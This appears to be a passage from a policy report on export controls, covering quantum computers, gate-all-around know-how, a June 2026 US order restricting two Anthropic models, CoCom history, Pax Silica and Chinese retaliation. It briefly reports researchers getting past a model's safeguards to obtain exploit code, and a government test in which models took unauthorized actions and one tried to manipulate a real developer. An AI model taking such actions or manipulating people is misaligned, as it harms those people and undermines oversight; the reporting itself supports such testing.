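| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | None: all need a licence |

Small differences in the error rate matter because errors accumulate. A calculation with 1,000 of these operations would finish without an error about 37% of the time at an error rate of 0.1% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and about 90% of the time at 0.01%. The limits are looser for larger machines because they can correct more errors. The rule does not cover annealing machines, which do not run calculations as a series of gates.

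The controls also cover parts and materials. Superconducting quantum processors typically work at about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero, so the list includes powerful cooling systems that can stay at or below 0.1 degrees above absolute zero for more than two days. The list also includes chips that work in extreme cold, amplifiers that pick up a qubit's faint signal, equipment for testing cold wafers, and specially purified silicon and germanium.

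The same rule controls the know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, which matter more for AI. A transistor's gate turns the current on and off. In this design, the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current, which reduces leakage and saves power. TSMC and Samsung use it in their most advanced chips. The control covers "process recipes", the settings for each manufacturing step, but not chip layouts.

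### How a country qualifies

The American rule requires a licence for exports to every country, but exempts countries whose own controls use equivalent technical limits. Officials decide which countries qualify for each item. Under this exception, called Implemented Export Controls, companies can send an item to a qualifying country, or from one qualifying country to another, without a licence. When a country does not qualify, officials will normally approve sales to close partners, refuse sales to China and Russia, and judge most others case by case.

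The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, dated 2 December 2024, lists the countries that qualify for the exception.

| Item | Qualifying countries besides the United States |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Slovenia and Spain |
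| Gate-all-around know-how | 13: the same countries except New Zealand |
| Cooling systems | 6: Britain, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway |
| Purified silicon and germanium | 5: Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway |

South Korea and Taiwan do not qualify for any item, even though Samsung and TSMC lead in gate-all-around chips. Their laws against leaking industrial secrets apparently do not count as equivalent export controls. A separate general licence lets American companies keep sharing gate-all-around know-how with Korean and Taiwanese partners on work that began by 6 September 2024.

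The lists only have to cover the same items, so Japan could qualify for quantum computers and still license a sale to China that the United States would have blocked. For chipmaking machines, the United States has sought more than matching lists from the Netherlands and Japan.

The reward is also modest. The bureau expected the whole rule to produce about 800 extra submissions, which would take about 400 hours to complete at its own estimate of half an hour per licence application. Companies probably gain more from not having to wait for an answer than from avoiding the paperwork.

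### Allies moved first

Several allies put export controls on quantum computers before the United States did, whereas Washington acted first on advanced chips and then pressed its allies to follow. Spain added quantum computers to its national control list in May 2023, France in March 2024, Britain in April and Canada in July. Seven countries qualified for the exception on the day the American rule took effect. Japan, whose own controls began that month, qualified 11 days later, and the Netherlands followed in December.

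*New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that several governments had adopted the same thresholds in their lists but would not disclose the scientific reasoning behind them. The United States published its own list two months later, in a rule that partly explained the thresholds.

National lists left gaps inside the EU because most member states had none. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven that had lists and notes that these could differ in wording and coverage. Sweden was one of the seven but was not on the American table.

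The EU closed these gaps by having its member states vote on the controls instead of relying on a vote that included Russia. The member states unanimously endorsed the new controls on 23 May 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*. The European Commission adopted them on 8 September. The European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the European Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months to object. The update took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the endorsement but two and a half years after Spain's list.

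The new EU entries are numbered in their own "500 series". Quantum computers are 4A506 in the EU and 4A906 in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission's delegated Regulation updating Annex I* shows that the update also covers cooling systems, for which France and Spain had not met the American standard. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) notes that the update brought EU controls closer to those of the United States, which already had many of them.

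Under this approach, each government has to amend its own law whenever the technology changes. Britain's latest amendments to its control lists were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

### Why agreement came more easily

Governments had little business to lose. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that quantum computing companies earned $650 million to $750 million worldwide in 2024, less than a tenth of what ASML earned from machine sales to China the following year. Bluefors, a Finnish company that leads the market for the coldest refrigerators, is the nearest equivalent to ASML but far smaller. Finland accepted controls on cooling systems within two weeks of the American rule.

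The United States also needed its allies' cooperation on quantum research. The bureau said in its rule that this research is spread across universities, companies and national laboratories around the world, and that whoever can use new discoveries quickly will have a major advantage. An American licence requirement without exceptions would have slowed the cooperation that American companies depend on.

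It also helped that the controls apply to exports to nearly all countries, so a government that prefers not to single out China did not have to. Because few companies had Chinese customers for such machines, few had a reason to lobby against the rules.

The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, which considers this early action a significant departure from previous export controls. The institute's analysts think governments should now worry less about what to deny an adversary and more about which parts of their own industry to sustain. But governments agreed on quantum computers in large part because little was at stake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they would agree as readily on a product that earns billions in China.

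### Limits for an unsettled technology

Critics can fairly question the 34-qubit threshold, because a large server can calculate anything that a 34-qubit machine can. To simulate a quantum computer exactly, an ordinary computer has to store 2ⁿ numbers for *n* qubits. For 34 qubits, that is about 17 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, which fits in the memory of one large server. The bureau defends the threshold by arguing that a small machine with very few errors may be easier to scale up than a large one with many.

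The steps in the table also produce odd results. Helios, a quantum computer that Quantinuum introduced in November 2025, has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08%. That is well above the 0.01% limit for its size, so the control does not cover it. With two more qubits and the same error rate, it would need a licence.

Nobody knows which design will win, and the controls on parts affect some designs more than others. Superconducting machines need the refrigerators on the list, while machines that hold individual atoms in place with lasers generally do not. If the laser-based design wins, the cooling controls will have restricted the wrong component, although the rule also covers control devices specially designed for any machine above the thresholds.

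### Foreign staff and open research

The bureau concluded that requiring deemed export licences for Chinese employees would be "devastating" to progress in quantum computing, because more than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents and the country has too few experts of its own.

The bureau therefore issued a general licence that lets employers share controlled quantum technology with Chinese and other affected staff. Employers must report on these staff every year and tell the bureau within 30 days when one leaves. The rules for gate-all-around know-how are stricter. A company can keep sharing it with Chinese employees hired by 6 September 2024, but needs a licence to share it with any hired later. The bureau also asked for comments on what would happen if it withdrew the general licence for quantum technology, so laboratories cannot be sure the licence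 will last.

European companies complain more about delay. QuIC, which represents Europe's quantum industry, wants faster licensing. It also wants the EU to add South Korea to EU001, a general authorisation that lets companies export most listed goods to a few close partners without individual licences. But QuIC's paper gives no data on how long licences take, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls*, so it is hard to tell how serious the delays are.

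### Weak evidence of effect

There is little public evidence that the controls have slowed China. Within months of the American rule, Chinese scientists presented Zuchongzhi 3.0, a superconducting processor with 105 qubits, as many as Google's Willow chip from the same period. The Chinese team must have done most of its work before the national lists matched, so the processor is not evidence that the controls failed. But it does show that China could build advanced machines of its own, so imported parts are a more promising target for controls than complete machines.

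Controls on parts may encourage Chinese suppliers. Wired-Gov's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) argues that they have already done so. By April 2025 a company in Hefei was assembling the ultra-cold refrigerators that quantum computers need. But that was only seven months after the American rule, and developing such a product would probably have taken longer. The United States had also put leading Chinese quantum laboratories on the Entity List in 2021, which gave them an earlier reason to look for suppliers at home.

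### Has the method reached AI?

The method covers some of the know-how and equipment for making AI chips. Besides gate-all-around transistors, the American exception applies to some etching machines and to electron microscopes for examining chips. It does not apply to finished AI chips, so an ally cannot get an exemption from the American AI chip controls by adopting the same controls.

The EU's 2025 list went a little further by also covering some advanced computing chips, and its next update, in force since 20 November 2026, added more integrated circuits, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. These controls could help stop traders from sending AI chips to China through Europe, if member states refuse the licences. But the United States has not offered easier access to AI chips in return.

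The United States has given the United Arab Emirates a similar reward on looser terms. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a more favoured group for trade in sensitive goods, citing its commitment to effective export controls. The Emirates did not have to qualify item by item, as countries do for quantum computers. The bureau kept licence requirements for advanced computing items, with some exceptions. It has also threatened to lower the status, in the American export control system, of countries that tolerate evasion of its AI chip rules.

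Washington did not use matching lists for AI models either. Its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models required a licence for every country and every foreigner, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026), so it treated Britain and Japan the same as China.

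## AI models: the June 2026 order against all foreign users

AI models are much easier to move than quantum computers or chipmaking machines. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own chips and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection.

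A licence rule can stop a company from sending model weights abroad, but preventing theft depends on the company's own security. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), said in October 2026 that leading labs could not keep a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

The methods for building a model spread through papers and people. Foreign-born staff make up as much as 70% of the technical workforce at the leading American labs, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A rule that withheld these methods from all foreigners would therefore keep engineers at many labs from doing their own jobs.

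A competitor can also learn from a stronger model through "distillation", in which it sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few months, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary.

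Cooperation against distillation has mostly been among American companies. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about it through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so Chinese labs need accounts that seem to belong to customers elsewhere. Allied governments, such as Singapore's or Britain's, could help by requiring firms that resell access to check who their customers are.

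The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful models, but exempted "open" models, whose weights anyone can download. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the exemption gave countries with limited access to American chips a reason to favour open models, and that China would benefit as the leading supplier of them. The rule lapsed in practice in May 2025.

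### The order and its stated reason

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use such models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

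Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The letter did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

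Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from Moonshot. If so, blocking this technique did not deny China any capability it lacked. Anthropic had an interest in that result. It also concedes that someone will probably find a much broader way around the safeguards eventually.

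The administration objected partly to Anthropic's behaviour. Officials had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

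The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its long-standing advice on remote computing. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

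### How access returned

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing members |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| 1 July | Public worldwide | Selected American organisations, with talks on adding foreign ones |

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give American agencies earlier access to its most capable models, quickly report serious ways around its safeguards to them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It made no similar promises to allied governments. The department can restrict access again whenever it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies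 on notice* (2026).

### What allies asked for

Britain, under then prime minister Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption so that its citizens and companies could regain access, but an American official said that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", according to a *New York Post* report reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for all countries at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

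An exemption by citizenship would have been hard to apply, because Anthropic could not tell a British user from a Chinese one. Exempting named organisations is easier, because they can check their own staff. G7 leaders discussed such a scheme for "trusted partners" at their summit in mid-June, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The United States approved named organisations on 26 June and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 too, but all the organisations were American.

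The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, repeated the argument the Commission had made against the AI Diffusion Rule, that Europe was not a security risk, according to Newman (2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

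Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls so that all of them apply similar standards. The Decoder reported that some European researchers wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

### Early access for security work

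Britain has had the best access of any ally. AISI, the government's testing body, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. In late July it ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated company networks and found 19 unauthorized actions by the models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A version of Mythos 5 without safety filters tried to manipulate a real software developer. American developers and officials can use such findings too, so cutting off AISI would also harm the United States.

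In September, the White House nevertheless cut off the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) early access to new American models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The *Financial Times* called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The White House wanted American officials to review new models first, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington until it restored the institute's access in October (Butcher).

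The EU waited longer. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). NATO was also cut off, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission could still use OpenAI's security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 only after Anthropic had released its successor.

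Allies still cannot tell how secure their access is. In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release, but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Do such orders push allies toward other models?

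Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a government that loses access to a model overnight will look for one that nobody can switch off. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open model it advertised as free of borders. Japan's Sakana AI promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

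Most of this evidence shows that alternatives exist, but it doesn't show that the order made allies choose them. Z.AI could not have built a model in a day, although it may have timed the release to follow the order. Singapore and the UAE chose Qwen in 2025, and much of the growth on OpenRouter also came before the order. OpenRouter's users are mainly developers, many of whom care about price, so its traffic is a poor guide to what allied governments do.

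European governments' later actions look more like hedging. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the EU's leading AI developer, but in late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI technology and critical minerals. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American AI, so it stands to gain if he is right.

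The order may do more harm to American plans to sell AI abroad. According to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the order showed that the strategy behind the government's AI export programme was no longer relevant to decision makers. A hospital or power company that builds its systems around an American model now has to plan for losing access to it.

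Defenders of the order can reply that a few weeks without a model is a small loss if the model could help attackers shut down a bank or a power grid. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed. Anthropic also thinks governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and public procedures. Allies share the concern. The heads of Britain's three intelligence agencies have reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists are using AI to attack sensitive infrastructure.

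This argument supports delaying a dangerous model, but it is a weak reason to divide the model's users by nationality. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign criminal, while a British team defending a hospital network would have needed a licence to use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened allies' cyber capabilities. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the American framework also leaves out open models, including China's. Attackers can therefore keep using those models whatever Washington decides about Claude.

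### Which partners matter

No ally holds a chokepoint in AI models comparable to ASML's in lithography. The most capable models are American, and China is the main alternative supplier, so allies can help more by testing and protecting models than by withholding technology.

Britain is the most important partner because of AISI, which can find dangerous behaviour that a developer has missed. Google DeepMind is also based in London, so British security services help protect one of the world's leading labs from theft. Other countries could take on some of the testing. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) recommends that Britain and the United States share their test results through an existing international network of government testing bodies.

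The UAE matters because of its data centres. When an American company runs a model in Abu Dhabi for nearby customers, it normally has to keep a copy of the weights there. A thief who got into the building or its network could copy the weights without removing any chips, so counting the chips would not reveal the theft. Any other country that hosts American models on a large scale, including close allies such as Japan, poses the same risk.

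France, Canada and Japan matter because they have their own AI developers, Mistral, Cohere and Sakana respectively. These companies compete with American ones, so Washington has little commercial reason to help them. But a good French or Japanese model would give governments that no longer trust American models an alternative to the Chinese model Qwen. Scott and Pan count open models among the American weaknesses that allied companies could help offset.

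## What brings allies in: shared threat, payment or pressure

The United States cut British and Japanese citizens off from Anthropic's models without first asking Britain or Japan. During the Cold War, however, it needed its allies' consent to change the export controls they shared. From 1949 to 1994, a group of Western governments called the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) limited sales of weapons and advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and China. Its disputes show when allies gave up business at American request and when they refused.

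### How CoCom worked

CoCom met in Paris, mostly in secret, and was not based on a treaty. At its largest it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear goods and one for industrial goods with military uses, and each government applied the lists through its own laws.

Members had to agree unanimously to change the lists, and to allow most sales of listed goods. A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed computer to Moscow had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could block. For less sensitive goods, the government could approve the sale itself and tell the other members.

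The exceptions made the embargo easier to accept but also weakened it. In the late 1970s, the United States requested more of them than any other member. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States refused for almost a decade to support exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union.

CoCom's members also adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union in 1952, during the Korean War. Britain wanted to trade with China and abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 despite American objections, and most other members soon did the same.

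### Why members complied

In the early years Washington combined payment with pressure. Western Europe was receiving American aid to rebuild after the war, and under the Battle Act of 1951 the president was to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. No president did so, but the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued in *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967* (1968) that fear of losing aid kept European governments compliant.

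*Economic Containment* (1992), by the American political scientist Michael Mastanduno, gives more weight to shared interests. In his account, allies generally accepted a narrow embargo on goods of military value but resisted when Washington tried to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole. They accepted a broad list during the Korean War and cut it sharply in 1954. American aid had also shrunk by then, so the timing fits both shared interests and aid as explanations. But aid alone can't easily explain why CoCom lasted four more decades.

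### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. European companies had already signed contracts to supply a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American designs, even under existing contracts.

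Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to honour its contract, ruling that the American ban was no excuse. Washington responded by cutting several European companies off from American goods and technology. When Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, he said the allies had agreed to work on tighter controls, but France promptly denied being part of any agreement. Gas began to flow in 1984.

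Reagan had weakened his case in April 1981, when he ended an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union. Europeans could complain that he was asking them to give up sales of machinery while American farmers kept selling wheat. A Dutch minister could make the same complaint today about American sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin compared many sanctions disputes and found that other governments were more likely to join when the leading country visibly accepted high costs itself.

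The pipeline dispute is an imperfect guide to the MATCH Act because Washington has more power over ASML than it had over the pipeline's suppliers. In 1982 the French company Alsthom could make the crucial turbine parts itself from American designs, whereas ASML would need years to replace its American light sources.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, delivered large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. To get export approval, the sellers had described the equipment as a simpler model.

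In December 1985, an employee of a Japanese trading company told CoCom about the sale, but Japanese officials at first found nothing wrong. The case became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. The next year Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and barred most federal agencies from buying the parent company's products. Japan lengthened prison sentences for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff.

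It is unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, whose submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. A Norwegian police investigation also found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment.

American pressure worked better on Japan in 1987 than on Europe in the 1982 pipeline dispute, largely because Japan had already accepted the shared export control that Toshiba Machine broke. Washington was demanding that Japan enforce that control better, whereas in 1982 it was trying to impose one that its European allies had rejected.

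### How far the comparison with China holds

Allies have much more to lose by restricting trade with China than they did with the Soviet Union, which bought only a few per cent of Western Europe's exports. China buys about a third of South Korea's chip exports. In *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2*, a 2026 report for the think tank ITIF, Atkinson, Balbontin and colleagues calculate that China's share of the world economy is twice what the Soviet share was in the early 1970s.

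They add that China can make good substitutes for much of what it cannot buy, and that its companies compete worldwide. ASML and SK Hynix therefore risk creating Chinese competitors if they give up customers in China, a risk that Western companies giving up Soviet customers almost never faced.

The threat is also less evenly shared than it was during the Cold War. Soviet troops were stationed in the middle of Germany, and most CoCom members had promised to fight alongside each other if the Soviet Union attacked. China threatens Taiwan directly and worries Japan, but few Dutch voters expect a war with China.

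Atkinson and colleagues nevertheless argue that if the White House intends to work with allies, it should set up a modern CoCom aimed at China. They concede that many members did not fully comply with the original, but consider it far better than today's informal arrangements. Robert Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" based on the G7, with common lists, shared licence data and joint approaches to other countries.

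These proposals leave open whether Washington would again accept CoCom's unanimity rule. Under that rule, the Netherlands could veto American sales of AI chips to China, just as the United States could veto Dutch sales of lithography machines. A president who wants to use chip sales in trade talks would probably refuse. Without a veto over American sales, allies would get much less in return for letting the United States veto theirs.

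### Pax Silica

The main American-led group on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, does not require its members to impose any controls. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Taiwan attended the founding summit only as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

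Governments have signed three documents connected with the group.

| Document | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 by June 2026 | Wider access to AI and more investment in it |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | 10 on the day | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure |

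The San Francisco Declaration comes closest to addressing technology transfer. The seven founders signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). One of its five working groups will deal with technology security. But the declaration contains no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times* and Euronews.

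The same article reports that some EU governments thought the text defined "sensitive technology" and "critical infrastructure" so broadly that Washington could use the definitions to demand new restrictions. The Commission did not get authority to sign in time for the ceremony, but American officials expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign later that week. France had already objected to the original initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe", a phrase that Tao (2026) quotes from Euronews in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*.

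Beijing describes the group in similar terms. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain, though the declaration has not yet stopped any shipments.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, on a trip mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, explains that the government had attended the launch but waited so that it could join alongside its European partners. The government hoped that looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing limits on ASML were enough.

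The Netherlands gave up little by joining, because the declaration is not binding and requires no payments, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). It also appears to have gained little, since even the softened bill covers machines that allies can now sell to China.

Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, calls it a "two-way street" in IANS's *AI security* (2026). He points to projects such as a manufacturing course developed with Stanford University and a $50 million grant for Panama to check cargo with AI. The cargo system could help find smuggled chips if it expands to other ports. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm that anyone had received the grant by mid-November.

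### Who pays

Export controls cost some allies much more than others. Park, a researcher at MIT, argued in June 2026 that Washington must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants allied controls to last. His main example is Japan, whose decision to join the controls in 2023 was controversial at home. He adds that agreement is hard to sustain even when governments share a goal, because the controls require years of diplomacy.

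The estimated losses from the MATCH Act support his point about uneven costs. ASML could lose up to $9 billion a year, and the three largest American toolmakers about $19 billion together. The Dutch economy is only about 4% the size of the American one, so the Dutch loss would be more than ten times as large relative to the size of each economy. The real gap would be smaller, since ASML buys many of its parts abroad.

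The United States has offered little money to offset such losses. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. That is less than 3% of what ASML could lose in a single year, and the fund is not meant to replace lost sales. Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

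Recent payments have mostly gone from allies to the United States. In 2025 Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in deals that lowered the tariffs President Trump had imposed or threatened. An ally that has just paid for access to the American market may not see export controls as a shared sacrifice.

*The Alliance Tax*, from China Focus at the University of California San Diego, argues that a lasting coalition needs burden-sharing, credible incentives and a purpose that allies can defend to their voters. One way for governments to share the burden would be a common fund that compensates companies for part of their lost sales. But the fund would have to estimate what the companies would have sold without the controls, and taxpayers might object to paying a company as profitable as ASML.

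Purchase guarantees are easier to design, because the buyer gets something for its money. They have worked against one kind of Chinese pressure. After China held back rare earths in 2010, a Japanese trading company and a state agency put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for long-term supply. With this and other measures, Japan cut China's share of its rare earth imports from around 90% to about 60% over the following decade. In 2025, the Pentagon adopted a similar method when it guaranteed a minimum price to the American producer MP Materials.

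Compensation would do less to resolve the Dutch complaint that Washington wants to decide what ASML may sell, and might make it worse if American officials set the conditions. Giving the Dutch a vote on what goes on the shared list would address the complaint more directly and cost the US Treasury nothing.

### How China raises the price

An ally that joins the controls also has to expect Chinese retaliation. China's strongest tool is its control over rare earths, which go into cars, missiles and factory robots. On 4 April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven of them, and magnets made from them, to any country. In October it announced wider rules that would have applied to some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It then suspended those rules.

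In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo presents the licensing as Beijing's answer to American chip controls and expects it to constrain Washington for a decade. The chip controls probably encouraged China to build the licensing system, but China imposed the licence requirements two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. The requirements also hurt companies whose governments had no part in the tariff decision. The Japanese carmaker Suzuki, for example, had to pause production of its Swift model.

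Retaliation can also change American policy. Rogowsky recounts that in May 2025 the United States began requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China. It dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. The German company Siemens owns one of the main suppliers of that software. It lost its Chinese customers for the software under the requirement and regained them within weeks through the bargain between Washington and Beijing.

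Trade bans on ordinary goods have a more mixed record. In 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, China blocked or heavily taxed Australian coal, barley, wine and other products. Exporters found new buyers for much of the coal and barley, though winemakers lost their largest market for three years. Australia kept its ban on Huawei, and China had lifted most of the measures by the end of 2024.

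Beijing also threatens individual companies. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese firms sue a business that carries out a foreign measure Beijing considers discriminatory. In May 2025 the commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce American guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips could be breaking that law. That October it put TechInsights, the Canadian firm that had found a TSMC die inside a Huawei processor, on a list of "unreliable" foreign organisations and barred Chinese companies from working with it. A company with a factory in China may therefore be unable to comply with both Chinese law and another country's.

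In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some for AI models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, so Singapore could keep using Alibaba's existing open models. But the controls would give Beijing more power over future models that Chinese companies keep closed and want to run in data centres abroad.

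### Could allies answer together?

Allies have little protection against this pressure if each faces it alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Strengthening Strategic Technology Cooperation Between South Korea and United States* recommends that the two countries plan a collective response to Chinese retaliation. It notes that their cooperation on chips, unlike a defence pact, does not treat an attack on one member as an attack on all.

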